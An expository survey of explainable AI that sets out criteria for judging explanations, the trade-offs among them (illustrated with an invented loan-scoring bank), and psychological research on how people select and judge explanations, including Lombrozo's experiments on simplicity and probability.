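# Trade-offs among criteria for good explanations in explainable AI

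## Explanations of AI systems and the criteria applied to them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to help people understand how AI models behave and why they give particular outputs. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. An engineer can read every number a neural network has learned and still not know what in the data it responds to. Researchers have therefore built methods that take a model and return something shorter and more readable, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered or a few if-then rules. Two such methods can return conflicting explanations of the same output, so people need ways to tell good explanations from bad ones. They can check whether an explanation is true of the model, how simple it is, how many cases it covers and whether it answers the question somebody asked. Improving an explanation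 on one of these criteria often means making it worse on another.

Philosophers call what needs explaining the *explanandum*. In XAI it is usually either one output of a model, which takes a *local* explanation, or the model's behaviour over all inputs, which takes a *global* one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, uses "explanation" for the process that produces the explaining information. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the information itself, which is closer to everyday speech. The *reader* is whoever receives and uses that information, such as a loan applicant, a regulator, an engineer, or another machine.

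### One loan decision, explained four ways

Take an invented bank. Its model scores applicants on yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and on years in their current job:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years

The bank lends to anyone who scores 80 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has held the same job for five years. The applicant scores 60 − 30 + 20 = 50, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant earns £42,000, owes £6,000, has held the same job for six years and scores 90.

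A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Many methods compute these numbers as Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a linear model like the bank's, one common version is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average. Income gets 2 × (30 − 42) = −24, debt gets −12 and years in the job get −4. These add up to −40, the difference between the model's output for this applicant and for the average one. When a US lender refuses credit, the law requires roughly an attribution without the numbers. The lender must state the "principal reasons" but not how each one counted against the applicant, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation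 Faithfulness* explains (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates the original and serves as its explanation. For the bank, it might be a short list of rules: refuse if income is below £35,000; otherwise refuse if debt is above £15,000; otherwise approve. This list matches the model's decision for this applicant, but it refuses a debt-free applicant with an income of £34,000 and five years in the job, whom the model approves with a score of 88. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, regard simplified models as useful for teaching trained professionals to predict what a system will do and how it might fail, provided people remember that the models are approximations.

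A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have produced a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions, and the Oxford Internet Institute describes it as the minimum conditions for an alternative outcome. An impact case study for the REF, Britain's national research assessment, gives the example of a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have been approved on £45,000. The same change would also lead to approval at the invented bank (90 − 30 + 20 = 80), but so would paying off the debt, and the counterfactual form gives no basis for choosing which of the two to tell the applicant. A counterfactual answers a *contrastive* question, "why refusal rather than approval?", in which approval is the *foil*. European law has moved towards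 this form. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a case about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of their credit rating, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The court added that handing over the algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

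The bank could also examine the model's internal computation. Suppose the model is a very small neural network with two units between input and output. One unit computes twice the income plus four times the years, which makes 80 for this applicant. The other computes three times the debt, which makes 30, and the output is the first minus the second. Engineers can test this account by switching off the debt unit, which raises the score from 50 to 80 and changes the refusal to an approval. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the search for accounts of this kind in real networks, which are much larger and whose units rarely correspond to a single clear quantity such as debt. Researchers look for *circuits*, parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They also train *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of a few features.

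Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also list two other forms of explanation: data attribution, which traces an output back to training examples, and the written reasoning of language models. With a language model's help, they classified 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with explanations in terms of recognisable concepts (a group that includes sparse autoencoders), 19% with mechanistic interpretability and 18% with feature attribution. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 70.6% had used feature attribution, an older method.

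### Truth about the model and truth about the world

Every explanation in the previous section concerns the bank's model. A correct explanation of that model does not show whether people on £30,000 actually default more often. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), *explanation* in XAI generally means an account of how a model works rather than how the world works.

Explaining a model's prediction is different from explaining the outcome it predicts, and the difference is clearest when a model predicts well for a bad reason. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on hospital-specific marks in the images. The marks were a good predictor because pneumonia rates also differed between hospitals. Accuracy on held-out data did not expose the problem, because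 test images usually come from the same collection as training images and contain the same coincidence. The model's reliance on the marks explains its predictions, but not why a patient has pneumonia.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports an experiment with a deliberately flawed classifier. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing any explanations, more than a third of the people trusted the classifier, and a little under half mentioned snow as one of their guesses about what it might be using. Trust dropped substantially after the same people saw explanations of individual predictions. The sample was small, but the experiment shows that a faithful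 explanation of a bad model is useful because it looks wrong, which alerts people to the model's fault.

Readers sometimes want an explanation of a model to reflect how features are related in the world. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the Shapley value. The *interventional* version changes a feature while ignoring its correlations with the others, so a feature the model never uses gets zero. The *observational* version shares credit among correlated features. When the researchers trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index, the observational version still assigned importance to body mass index, because it correlates with waist size and other inputs the model did have. In one obvious sense this misdescribes the model, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using an excluded characteristic through features correlated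 with it.

Neither the interventional nor the observational version was better in general. On data from LendingClub, an online lender, Chen and colleagues took each applicant's highest-ranked features and set them to the average one at a time, up to ten. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one. But when they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking was better at identifying those 40. A refused applicant has to deal with the lender's actual model, while a biologist cares about the genes and would be willing to use a different model. The choice can also depend on access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for estimating feature importance without querying the model, so its estimates can only aim to be true to the data.

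### The criteria, and the confusion of names

Philosophers have long discussed what makes one explanation better than another, mostly with scientific theories in mind, and they call the relevant properties *explanatory virtues*. In *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, Zukerman (2024) collects these virtues from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and applies them to XAI by treating the model's workings and outputs as the observations and the explanation as the theory that accounts for them. She starts from the philosopher Michael Keas's classification and adds a group for coverage. She also matches the groups to Bas van Fraassen's 1980 distinction between *epistemic* virtues, which make a theory valuable as a means of understanding the world, and *pragmatic* virtues, which concern its usefulness and give reasons to prefer it that do not depend on its truth.

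| Group | Some of its virtues | What a good explanation of a model does | Epistemic or pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | accuracy, explanatory depth | accounts correctly for how the model reached its output | epistemic |
| Coherential | consistency, fit with warranted beliefs, conservativeness | avoids contradiction; makes the output less surprising | some of each |
| Coverage | completeness, scope, unification | applies to more inputs, or more kinds of input | pragmatic |
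| Aesthetic | simplicity, modesty | gets by with fewer concepts or rules | pragmatic |
| Diachronic | durability, fruitfulness | does not apply: these concern how a theory fares over time | epistemic |

Van Fraassen's and Zukerman's categories don't match exactly. Van Fraassen counted "empirical strength" as epistemic, while Zukerman equates it with modesty, which is in a group she labels pragmatic. The distinction is still useful. If simplicity is a pragmatic virtue, the shortness of the bank's rule list gives the applicant a reason to prefer it, but no reason to think it matches the model.

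Most of the criteria in XAI have an earlier counterpart in this table. *Faithfulness*, or truth about the model, corresponds to evidential accuracy. Zukerman writes that an accurate explanation of a decision tree's prediction mentions every feature on the path to it. The philosophical literature gives little help with measuring faithfulness. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) points out that work on what makes explanations good tends to assume that the candidates are true, whereas in machine learning the explanation is often only an approximation, so its accuracy has to be checked. *Simplicity* comes from the aesthetic group and *generality* from coverage. As an example of a more general explanation, Zukerman gives one that says a car is acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot, and adds that the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with those features.

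*Coherence* with what the reader believes is easy to confuse with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Zukerman judges coherence by fit with warranted beliefs, and she allows that an explanation can meet this standard while reporting that the model contradicts accepted knowledge. For example, "The classifier looked for snow" meets this standard but may seem implausible to someone who assumes that the classifier works. As a result, according to Dembinsky and colleagues, when a heatmap of the image regions behind a decision looks odd, a person cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the method that drew the heatmap.

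*Relevance* is how far an explanation answers the reader's question and serves the reader's purpose. It has no separate entry in Zukerman's catalogue, perhaps because people usually judge scientific theories without one particular reader in mind. It appears in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), where an explanation for someone repairing a system should help with the repair. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) draw on the philosopher Carlos Zednik to make the similar point that a model's developer typically asks how it turns inputs into outputs, while a person affected by a decision asks why it was made.

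Philosophers and XAI researchers both name these criteria inconsistently. In philosophy, Peter Lipton uses "precision" to mean fit with the evidence, while Stathis Psillos uses it to mean causal adequacy. Fit with the evidence is also called "accuracy", "empirical adequacy" and "data priority". In XAI, *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) reports that faithfulness goes by "relevance", "gold set", "infidelity" and "sensitivity-n". "Sensitivity" is also the usual word for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives it as a synonym for generality. "Completeness" means covering more cases in Zukerman's catalogue, but Shanklin and colleagues note that some XAI authors use it to mean faithfulness.

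Even if everyone agreed on a word, standard measures of faithfulness could still rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin and colleagues prove. They trace this to explanations that do not make a definite claim. Suppose the bank tells its applicant only that the reason was "debt". This could mean that the application would have been approved with an ordinary level of debt, which is false, because with the average £6,000 the score is still only 62. It could also mean that this much debt is enough to get an otherwise average applicant rejected, which is true, because the score is then 78. Given such ambiguity, it is unsurprising that 44.1% of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a problem.

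### Trade-offs

Two criteria trade off when improving an explanation on one makes it worse on the other. Adding rules for debt-free applicants and long-serving employees would make the bank's rule list match the model more closely, but would also make it longer. The two criteria don't always conflict, because a poorly written list can be made both shorter and closer to the model. Suppose a list of two rules agrees with the model on 90 of every 100 applicants, a list of four rules on 88, and a list of six rules on 97. The two-rule list is shorter than the four-rule list and agrees with the model more often, so the choice is between the two-rule and six-rule lists.

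An explanation is *Pareto-optimal* when no available alternative is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. Switching between two Pareto-optimal explanations with different scores therefore improves the score on some criterion and worsens it on another. The set of all Pareto-optimal explanations is the *Pareto front*, which algorithms can sometimes compute.

The right balance among these criteria depends on how the explanation will be used. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats faithfulness, complexity and two kinds of stability as properties that any method must balance to suit the task. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list on which every item works, because acting on a wrong one wastes effort. The scientist has time to weed out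 false leads from a long list, but a missing item might mean a missed discovery.

All of these trade-offs compare explanations of a single model. A much more disputed trade-off, between predictive performance and interpretability, compares different models. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) state the thesis that, for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and raising its explainability necessarily lowers its performance. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects this thesis and argues that developers should build models that need no separate explanation for high-stakes decisions. Crook and colleagues doubt that she is right about every domain. They point out that decades of work on simpler models for image recognition and language never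 produced any that performed as well as large networks. They also want development time counted as a third quantity, since a model that is both accurate and interpretable may take very long to find even if it exists.

For tabular data, recent evidence tends to support Rudin's view. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network made interpretable with a sparse autoencoder. It matched the opaque models on some datasets and fell slightly behind the best of them on another. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own test of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets cannot settle the question because it includes no opaque models. They did find that methods built to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

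Even if that argument is right, the other trade-offs remain. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so it is perfectly faithful. The bank could print its one-line formula on the refusal letter, but no applicant could use a decision tree with ten thousand branches, even though it would be just as faithful.

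## How people select and judge explanations

Almost any event has more causes than people want to hear about, and a decision tree with ten thousand branches is an extreme case of the same problem. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based an experiment on a story, a few paragraphs long, about a fatal car crash. When another psychologist, Denis Hilton, diagrammed the story's causal chain, he found over 20 events and 30 causes. People who explain such a crash mention only a few of these causes.

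The computer scientist Tim Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that XAI researchers should learn from how people select and judge explanations. He complained that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay reader. He drew four main findings from a survey of over 250 social science publications. People ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another. They select one or two causes, and the selection is biased. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is also social, and the explainer takes into account what the listener already believes. All four findings concern everyday explanations of particular events, so in XAI they apply mainly to local explanations.

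### Finding the causes

People can rarely observe causes directly, so they come up with hypotheses and judge which one fits best, or they imagine that a possible cause was absent and ask whether the event would still have happened. Miller describes an experiment in which Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they watched two balls collide. The participants looked along the path a ball would have taken without the collision.

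People cannot imagine undoing every event in a causal chain, so they undo some events more readily than others. Kahneman and Tversky gave readers one of two versions of a story about a crash. In one, the victim, Mr Jones, took an unusual route home. In the other, he took his normal route but left early. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", readers of each version tended to undo whatever was unusual in it.

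Miller thought that an AI system could explain its own decisions without inferring their causes, because the causes would be known with certainty. This is reasonable for a program that plans with explicit goals and rules, but not for a neural network, where finding the causes is most of the difficulty. Research on how people select explanations can help in choosing which causes to mention, but only after someone has identified them.

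### Selecting a few

The philosopher Peter Lipton contrasts the foil with the *fact*, the event that happened. Under his *difference condition*, an explanation of why the fact occurred rather than the foil must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's history. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies images of arthropods. In the program's simple model, flies and beetles both have six legs, two wings, compound eyes and no stinger, but a fly has five eyes and a beetle has two. If someone asks why the program labelled an image "fly" rather than "beetle", an explanation that cites the five eyes meets the condition, but one that cites only the six legs does not, because a beetle would have had them too.

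Lipton pointed out that this makes contrastive questions easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only what differs, not all the causes. But several differences often meet the condition. A spider differs from a beetle in its legs, wings, number of eyes and type of eyes, and the explanation from Miller's program includes only the legs. If the best explanation is the one that highlights the most differences, as the philosopher Germund Hesslow held, it should have included all four.

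People narrow the candidates down further by looking for something abnormal. Hilton and Ben Slugoski give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Oxygen in the atmosphere was certainly one of the causes, while faulty seals were, as Miller puts it, a likely cause but not a known one. The less certain cause is still the better explanation, because every shuttle launches through oxygen and most do not explode. Oxygen therefore does not distinguish this launch from the others, and the listener already takes it for granted.

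People also judge explanations by whether the cause was intentional. Hilton and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of an accident on an icy road. Participants rated somebody deliberately spraying the road above an unintentional spill, and the spill above water from a storm. People will also trace a causal chain back past an abnormal cause to reach an intentional one. For example, they accept poison as the explanation for a death, but if they learn that somebody deliberately put it in the food, they cite that act instead.

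Lipton also argued that people prefer necessary causes. Suppose either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow long, but only at certain temperatures. Temperature is the better explanation, even if we know which mutation the beetle has, because the other mutation would have done just as well. Necessity can come in degrees. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern give a cause a *responsibility* of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a three-person panel refuses a loan by two votes to one, either member who voted to refuse could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each of the two has a responsibility of 1. If all three vote to refuse, one other vote would have to change first, so N is 1 and each member has a responsibility of 1/2. People also prefer *robust* causes, which would have had the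 same effect even if other conditions had been somewhat different.

Probabilities alone make poor explanations. Miller imagines a student who asks why they scored 50% in an exam. Being told that most students scored about 50% would not satisfy them. Explaining why most students scored that would be better, and explaining why this student did would be better still.

The difference condition is useful only to someone who knows the foil, and people often leave the foil out of their questions. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he answered that that was where the money was, which would have suited someone who wondered why he did not rob other places. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how people work out the intended foil. They gave 200 people 15 short vignettes. One group chose what a person asking "why?" had in mind from three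 options. Three other groups chose what could happen next, what was closest to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. Choices of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.58 for what could happen next and 0.62 for closeness.

Miller suggested that a system could treat the normal case as the default foil. Besch and Gerstenberg's result suggests that a default fixed before the outcome is known would often be wrong, because the outcome changes what people think the alternatives were. Nobody had actually asked the questions in the vignettes, so the experiment measures whether readers agree with each other, not whether they are right. Language models agreed with people less reliably. The top answer from GPT-5.2, since superseded, matched people's top answer in 10 of the 15 vignettes. The older Llama-3.1-70B matched it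 in 12, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 5, as expected from guessing among three options.

### Judging the result

The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence has seven principles for how an explanation should fit with what a person already believes. Other things being equal, an explanation is also better if it cites fewer causes, which is a kind of simplicity, and if it explains more, which is a kind of generality. Explaining more may here mean covering more facts about one case rather than covering more cases.

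Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested both preferences with stories like that of Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and suffers from nausea. Three narrow explanations each account for one symptom: she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis, or has a stomach virus. A conjunctive explanation combines all three, while a broad explanation is that she is pregnant. This separates Thagard's two preferences, because pregnancy explains more than a narrow explanation with the same number of causes, and explains the same symptoms as the conjunction with fewer causes. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016) reports that participants tended to prefer a narrow explanation when Cheryl had only the symptom it accounted for, but strongly favoured pregnancy when she had all three.

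The result fits Thagard's theory, but it would also be expected if people cared only about probability. If each condition affected one woman in a hundred, independently of the others, the probability of pregnancy would be 1 in 100, and the probability of the other three conditions occurring together would be 1 in a million. Lombrozo raises this objection and ran later experiments that gave participants information about probabilities. Simplicity still had some influence in those experiments.

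### Explanation as conversation

Hilton's *conversational model* treats causal explanation as something one person gives to another. The explainer first diagnoses the cause, then presents it to fill a gap in the listener's knowledge. A true answer can therefore fail if it addresses a different question or repeats what the listener already knew. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and explained the assault to someone else. They chose different causes depending on whether that person already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight.

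Hilton took his rules for presenting explanations from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed four groups of *maxims* that cooperative speakers follow:

- *Quality*: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- *Quantity*: be as informative as the conversation requires, but no more so.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

These maxims work as criteria for explanations, but they can conflict. Even within the maxims of quantity, giving enough information can conflict with not giving too much. The bank in the previous section could tell its refused applicant only that their income was too low. That would be brief, but it would leave out that paying off the debt would also have led to approval, which the applicant would surely want to know. The bank could also explain how it counts years in the current job. This would be too much for most applicants,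 but it might be the most useful part for one about to change jobs.

Irrelevant details can mislead readers as well as waste their time. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told people that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. When they added irrelevant details about David, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up experiment, Tetlock and colleagues told participants that the details were picked at random from David's history, and the effect disappeared. People apparently assume that a speaker has a reason for including each detail. A feature attribution that lists forty inputs, most of them negligible, could mislead its reader in the same way.

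The relevance of an explanation also depends on the listener's task. Nadya Vasilyeva and colleagues asked some participants to find what caused an organism's trait, others to sort organisms into categories, and others to say what a trait was for. Each group preferred the kind of explanation that suited its task. This makes it hard to derive a general ranking of explanations from people's ratings, since the same people might have rated them differently for another task.

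### From preference to quality

Most of these experiments measured which explanations people choose or rate highly. They provide good evidence about simplicity and relevance, and show that a refused applicant will probably want a short answer that addresses the right foil. They provide much less evidence about faithfulness. The experimenters usually supplied the causes, so participants had little need to ask whether an explanation was true, which is often the main question with an AI system.

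Miller regards truth as necessary for a good explanation, but his definition of a "truth condition" includes facts that the listener only considers likely. In XAI terms, an explanation could then meet the condition by being plausible without being faithful. He also writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when the goal is to create trust, and he acknowledges that the explainer's goal then differs from the listener's, which is to understand. This would give a bank with a faulty model a reason to offer applicants a misleading explanation.

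Even the sound parts of everyday practice may not suit every reader of an AI explanation. Suppose a lender's model marks down everybody from one district. The markdown is normal for applicants from that district, so an explainer who looks for abnormal causes will mention a late payment instead. The applicant may be content with that, but an auditor needs to know about the district. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber also dispute how widely contrast applies, denying that every "why" question has a hidden foil. People who are curious how something came about may want the whole chain of causes, and Lipton's condition would exclude most of it.

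Recent user studies give mixed support to the claim that people want contrastive, selective explanations. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) reports a 2022 survey in which 698 people each read one of six scenarios and ranked six explanations of an AI decision. Overall, people ranked the complete explanation, which listed all the factors, above every contrastive one for trust, usefulness and ease of understanding. The main exception was a refused loan, for which they preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with a successful applicant. The result is only limited evidence against Miller, because "complete" here meant a handful of factors and not a full causal history. More worryingly, about a fifth of participants justified their ranking in written comments by naming features they considered important or unnecessary, with remarks such as "income matters".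 They were judging the explanation by their own beliefs about loans or films, and had no way to check it against the model.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared people's preferences among explanations with the effects of those explanations. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent is a program that chooses actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences, so anyone who can read the program can see its reasons. In one example, the agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts: the agent had its own card, and it prefers using that card to borrowing one.

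Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants preferred the contrastive answer in two of six scenarios and the full answer in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. Yet people who received contrastive answers trusted both systems more than those who received full ones (a median of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot). Neither kind of answer produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two scenarios people who received full answers were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation. Winikoff could count more trust as a success because the systems were behaving properly. The experiment does not show whether contrastive answers would also raise trust in a robot that was making mistakes.

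A badly chosen foil can make a contrastive answer leave out useful information, as happened in one of the scenarios in which people preferred the full answer. The contrastive answer explained why the robot had not flipped the pancake by tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had not been expecting a toss.

Better evidence for contrastive explanations comes from an experiment that tested what people could do afterwards. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose exercises for others, most of them with AI help. One model recommended an answer, a second predicted what an average person would have said (the foil), and the explanation covered only the differences between the two. People who received these explanations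 became better at the task on their own than people who received ordinary justifications of the AI's choice, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Predicted foils also led to more learning than random ones, but this effect was only marginally significant, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the choice of foil matters.

### Evidence instead of recommendations

Miller later turned against the way decision-support tools use explanations. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes contrastive explanation in these tools as persuasion. The tool gives reasons for the option it recommends and against the alternatives, but never gives reasons against its recommendation. Miller cites studies in which people paid little attention to the reasons and either followed wrong recommendations or ignored right ones.

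In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the person proposes a hypothesis and the tool supplies evidence for and against it, without having to recommend anything. A doctor who suspects that a skin lesion is a basal cell carcinoma might learn that its colour, scarring and position on the back support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. The tool then helps explain the patient's symptoms rather than the AI's diagnosis, although the evidence still comes from a model that may be wrong. Miller maintains that the four properties of explanation from his earlier survey still apply. He recommends the approach for important decisions that people have time to think about, but admits that they may ignore the evidence, just as they ignore explanations, or find the approach too much work.

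In the first controlled comparison, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They measured how strongly a feature x supports a hypothesis h by its *weight of evidence*:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

If 60% of high-priced houses were well built but only 20% of the others were, good construction would be three times as likely in a high-priced house as in another house. The logarithm of 3 is positive, so good construction would count as evidence for a high price. One group of participants saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels. The third group made more accurate decisions than the first and followed fewer wrong predictions, but also went against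 slightly more correct ones.

A later experiment found no gain in accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI's advice was right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller calculated each person's threshold for saying yes, c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the rate of correct "yes" answers, F is the rate of mistaken ones, and Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that the person needs less evidence to say yes. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with having no AI, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who saw evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to the no-AI level, but they were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

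Benk and Miller regard the lower threshold for saying yes as a bias that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. But people working without AI were already reluctant to say yes, so a lower threshold meant fewer missed themes as well as more false ones. That would be a bad trade-off for a forensic analyst identifying suspects, but might be a good one for a doctor deciding whom to send for a second test.

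## Simplicity against probability

Pregnancy was the simplest explanation of Cheryl's symptoms, but it was probably also the most likely. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) points out that Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked how probable each cause was. In every story, multiplying the probabilities given for the three causes produced a lower number than the probability given for the single cause. To test whether people value simplicity itself, an experimenter has to decide what counts as simpler and then set simplicity against probability.

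### Ways to measure simplicity

Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, give the example of Billy, who is tired and losing weight. He may have insomnia and a poor appetite that arose separately, or depression may have caused both. The explanation without depression is simpler by *number of causes*, since it has two causes instead of three. The explanation with depression is simpler by *number of unexplained causes*, since only the depression is unexplained.

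*Description length* is the number of symbols, usually bits, needed to write an explanation down, and it depends on the code. The explanation with depression is longer in plain English, but it can be shorter in an efficient code, which gives shorter names to more common things. The ideal name for something with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. Suppose insomnia and poor appetite each arise on their own in one person in eight, and depression affects one in sixteen and always causes both. Insomnia and poor appetite then take 3 bits each, or 6 in total, while depression takes 4 and its consequences add none. If only one person in 128 were depressed, depression would take 7 bits, and the explanation without it would be shorter. In such a code, the shortest explanation is the most probable one, so simplicity and probability cannot conflict. The full method, *minimum description length*, adds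 the bits needed to record whatever the explanation fails to predict, and researchers have applied it to sparse autoencoders.

*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that produces a given object. Pacer and Lombrozo note that it works well for sequences, such as guessing the next letter of "banan_", but that many everyday cases are hard to express as sequences. For explanations as short as Billy's, the ranking could depend entirely on the language, since one language might have a one-letter command for depression. No general procedure can find the shortest program. Kolmogorov complexity can also differ greatly from length on the page. A table of the invented bank's decisions for every combination of income, debt and years in the job would fill a book, yet a program that prints it needs little more than the bank's one-line formula. The bank's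 three-line rule list is far easier to read than the table, but the shortest program that produces the list may be no shorter than the one that produces the table.

Most of the experiments below measure simplicity by counting causes or unexplained causes. XAI researchers often use a similar measure, the number of features or rules in an explanation. Simplicity can also be defined by how often readers make mistakes when applying an explanation, which this number does not show.

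### Diseases on planet Zorg

Lombrozo asked students to imagine that they were doctors treating aliens, and to choose the "most satisfying" explanation for one alien's sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, a second causes only the soreness, and a third causes only the spots. When the students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the first disease over the other two together. Many justified this by saying that one disease was more likely than two, which is reasonable if all three are about equally rare.

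Lombrozo's second experiment therefore gave 144 people the frequency of each disease. In one version, 50 of 750 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, and 250 and 220 had the other two diseases. The probability of Tritchet's syndrome is 50/750, or 0.067. If the other two diseases are independent, the probability of having both is 250/750 × 220/750, or 0.098 (about 73 aliens). Tritchet's syndrome and the pair would each certainly produce the symptoms, so the symptoms do not favour either explanation, and the pair remains about one and a half times as probable. The pair would also have the shorter description in the efficient code described above, at 3.4 bits against 3.9. Yet 61% of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome.

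Other participants saw different frequencies. In a third experiment, 108 people saw no numbers and instead watched test results for 75 aliens per disease, a few at a time. The table gives the percentage who chose the single disease. Each figure comes from only 18 people in the second experiment and 27 in the third, so small differences mean little.

| Probability of the two diseases, compared with the one | Chose one disease (numbers given) | Chose one disease (cases shown) |
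|---|---|---|
| one fifteenth | 94% | 96% |
| slightly higher | 89% | 59% |
| one and a half times | 61% | not tested |
| twice | 67% | 56% |
| ten times | 39% | 41% |

From the second experiment, Lombrozo estimated that participants took reasonable account of the frequencies but started out favouring the single disease by a factor of about four (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). She treated the percentage of participants who chose an explanation as the probability that the group gave it. A participant who always picked the likelier explanation would switch to the pair of diseases as soon as it became more probable. The factor of four therefore describes the group, and some participants may have had no bias.

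After choosing an explanation, participants in the third experiment estimated how common each disease was. Tritchet's syndrome (under another name) had affected about 7% of the aliens they saw. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable, people who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among people who had chosen the pair. When the pair was ten times as probable, the averages were 29% and 10%, although that difference was not significant on its own. The two groups' estimates for the other two diseases did not differ in this way, so poor estimation in general does not explain the gap. Lombrozo concluded that choosing the simple explanation had probably distorted people's memory of the evidence. Pacer and Lombrozo later varied whether people explained or estimated first, and also concluded that committing to a simpler but less likely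 explanation distorts memory.

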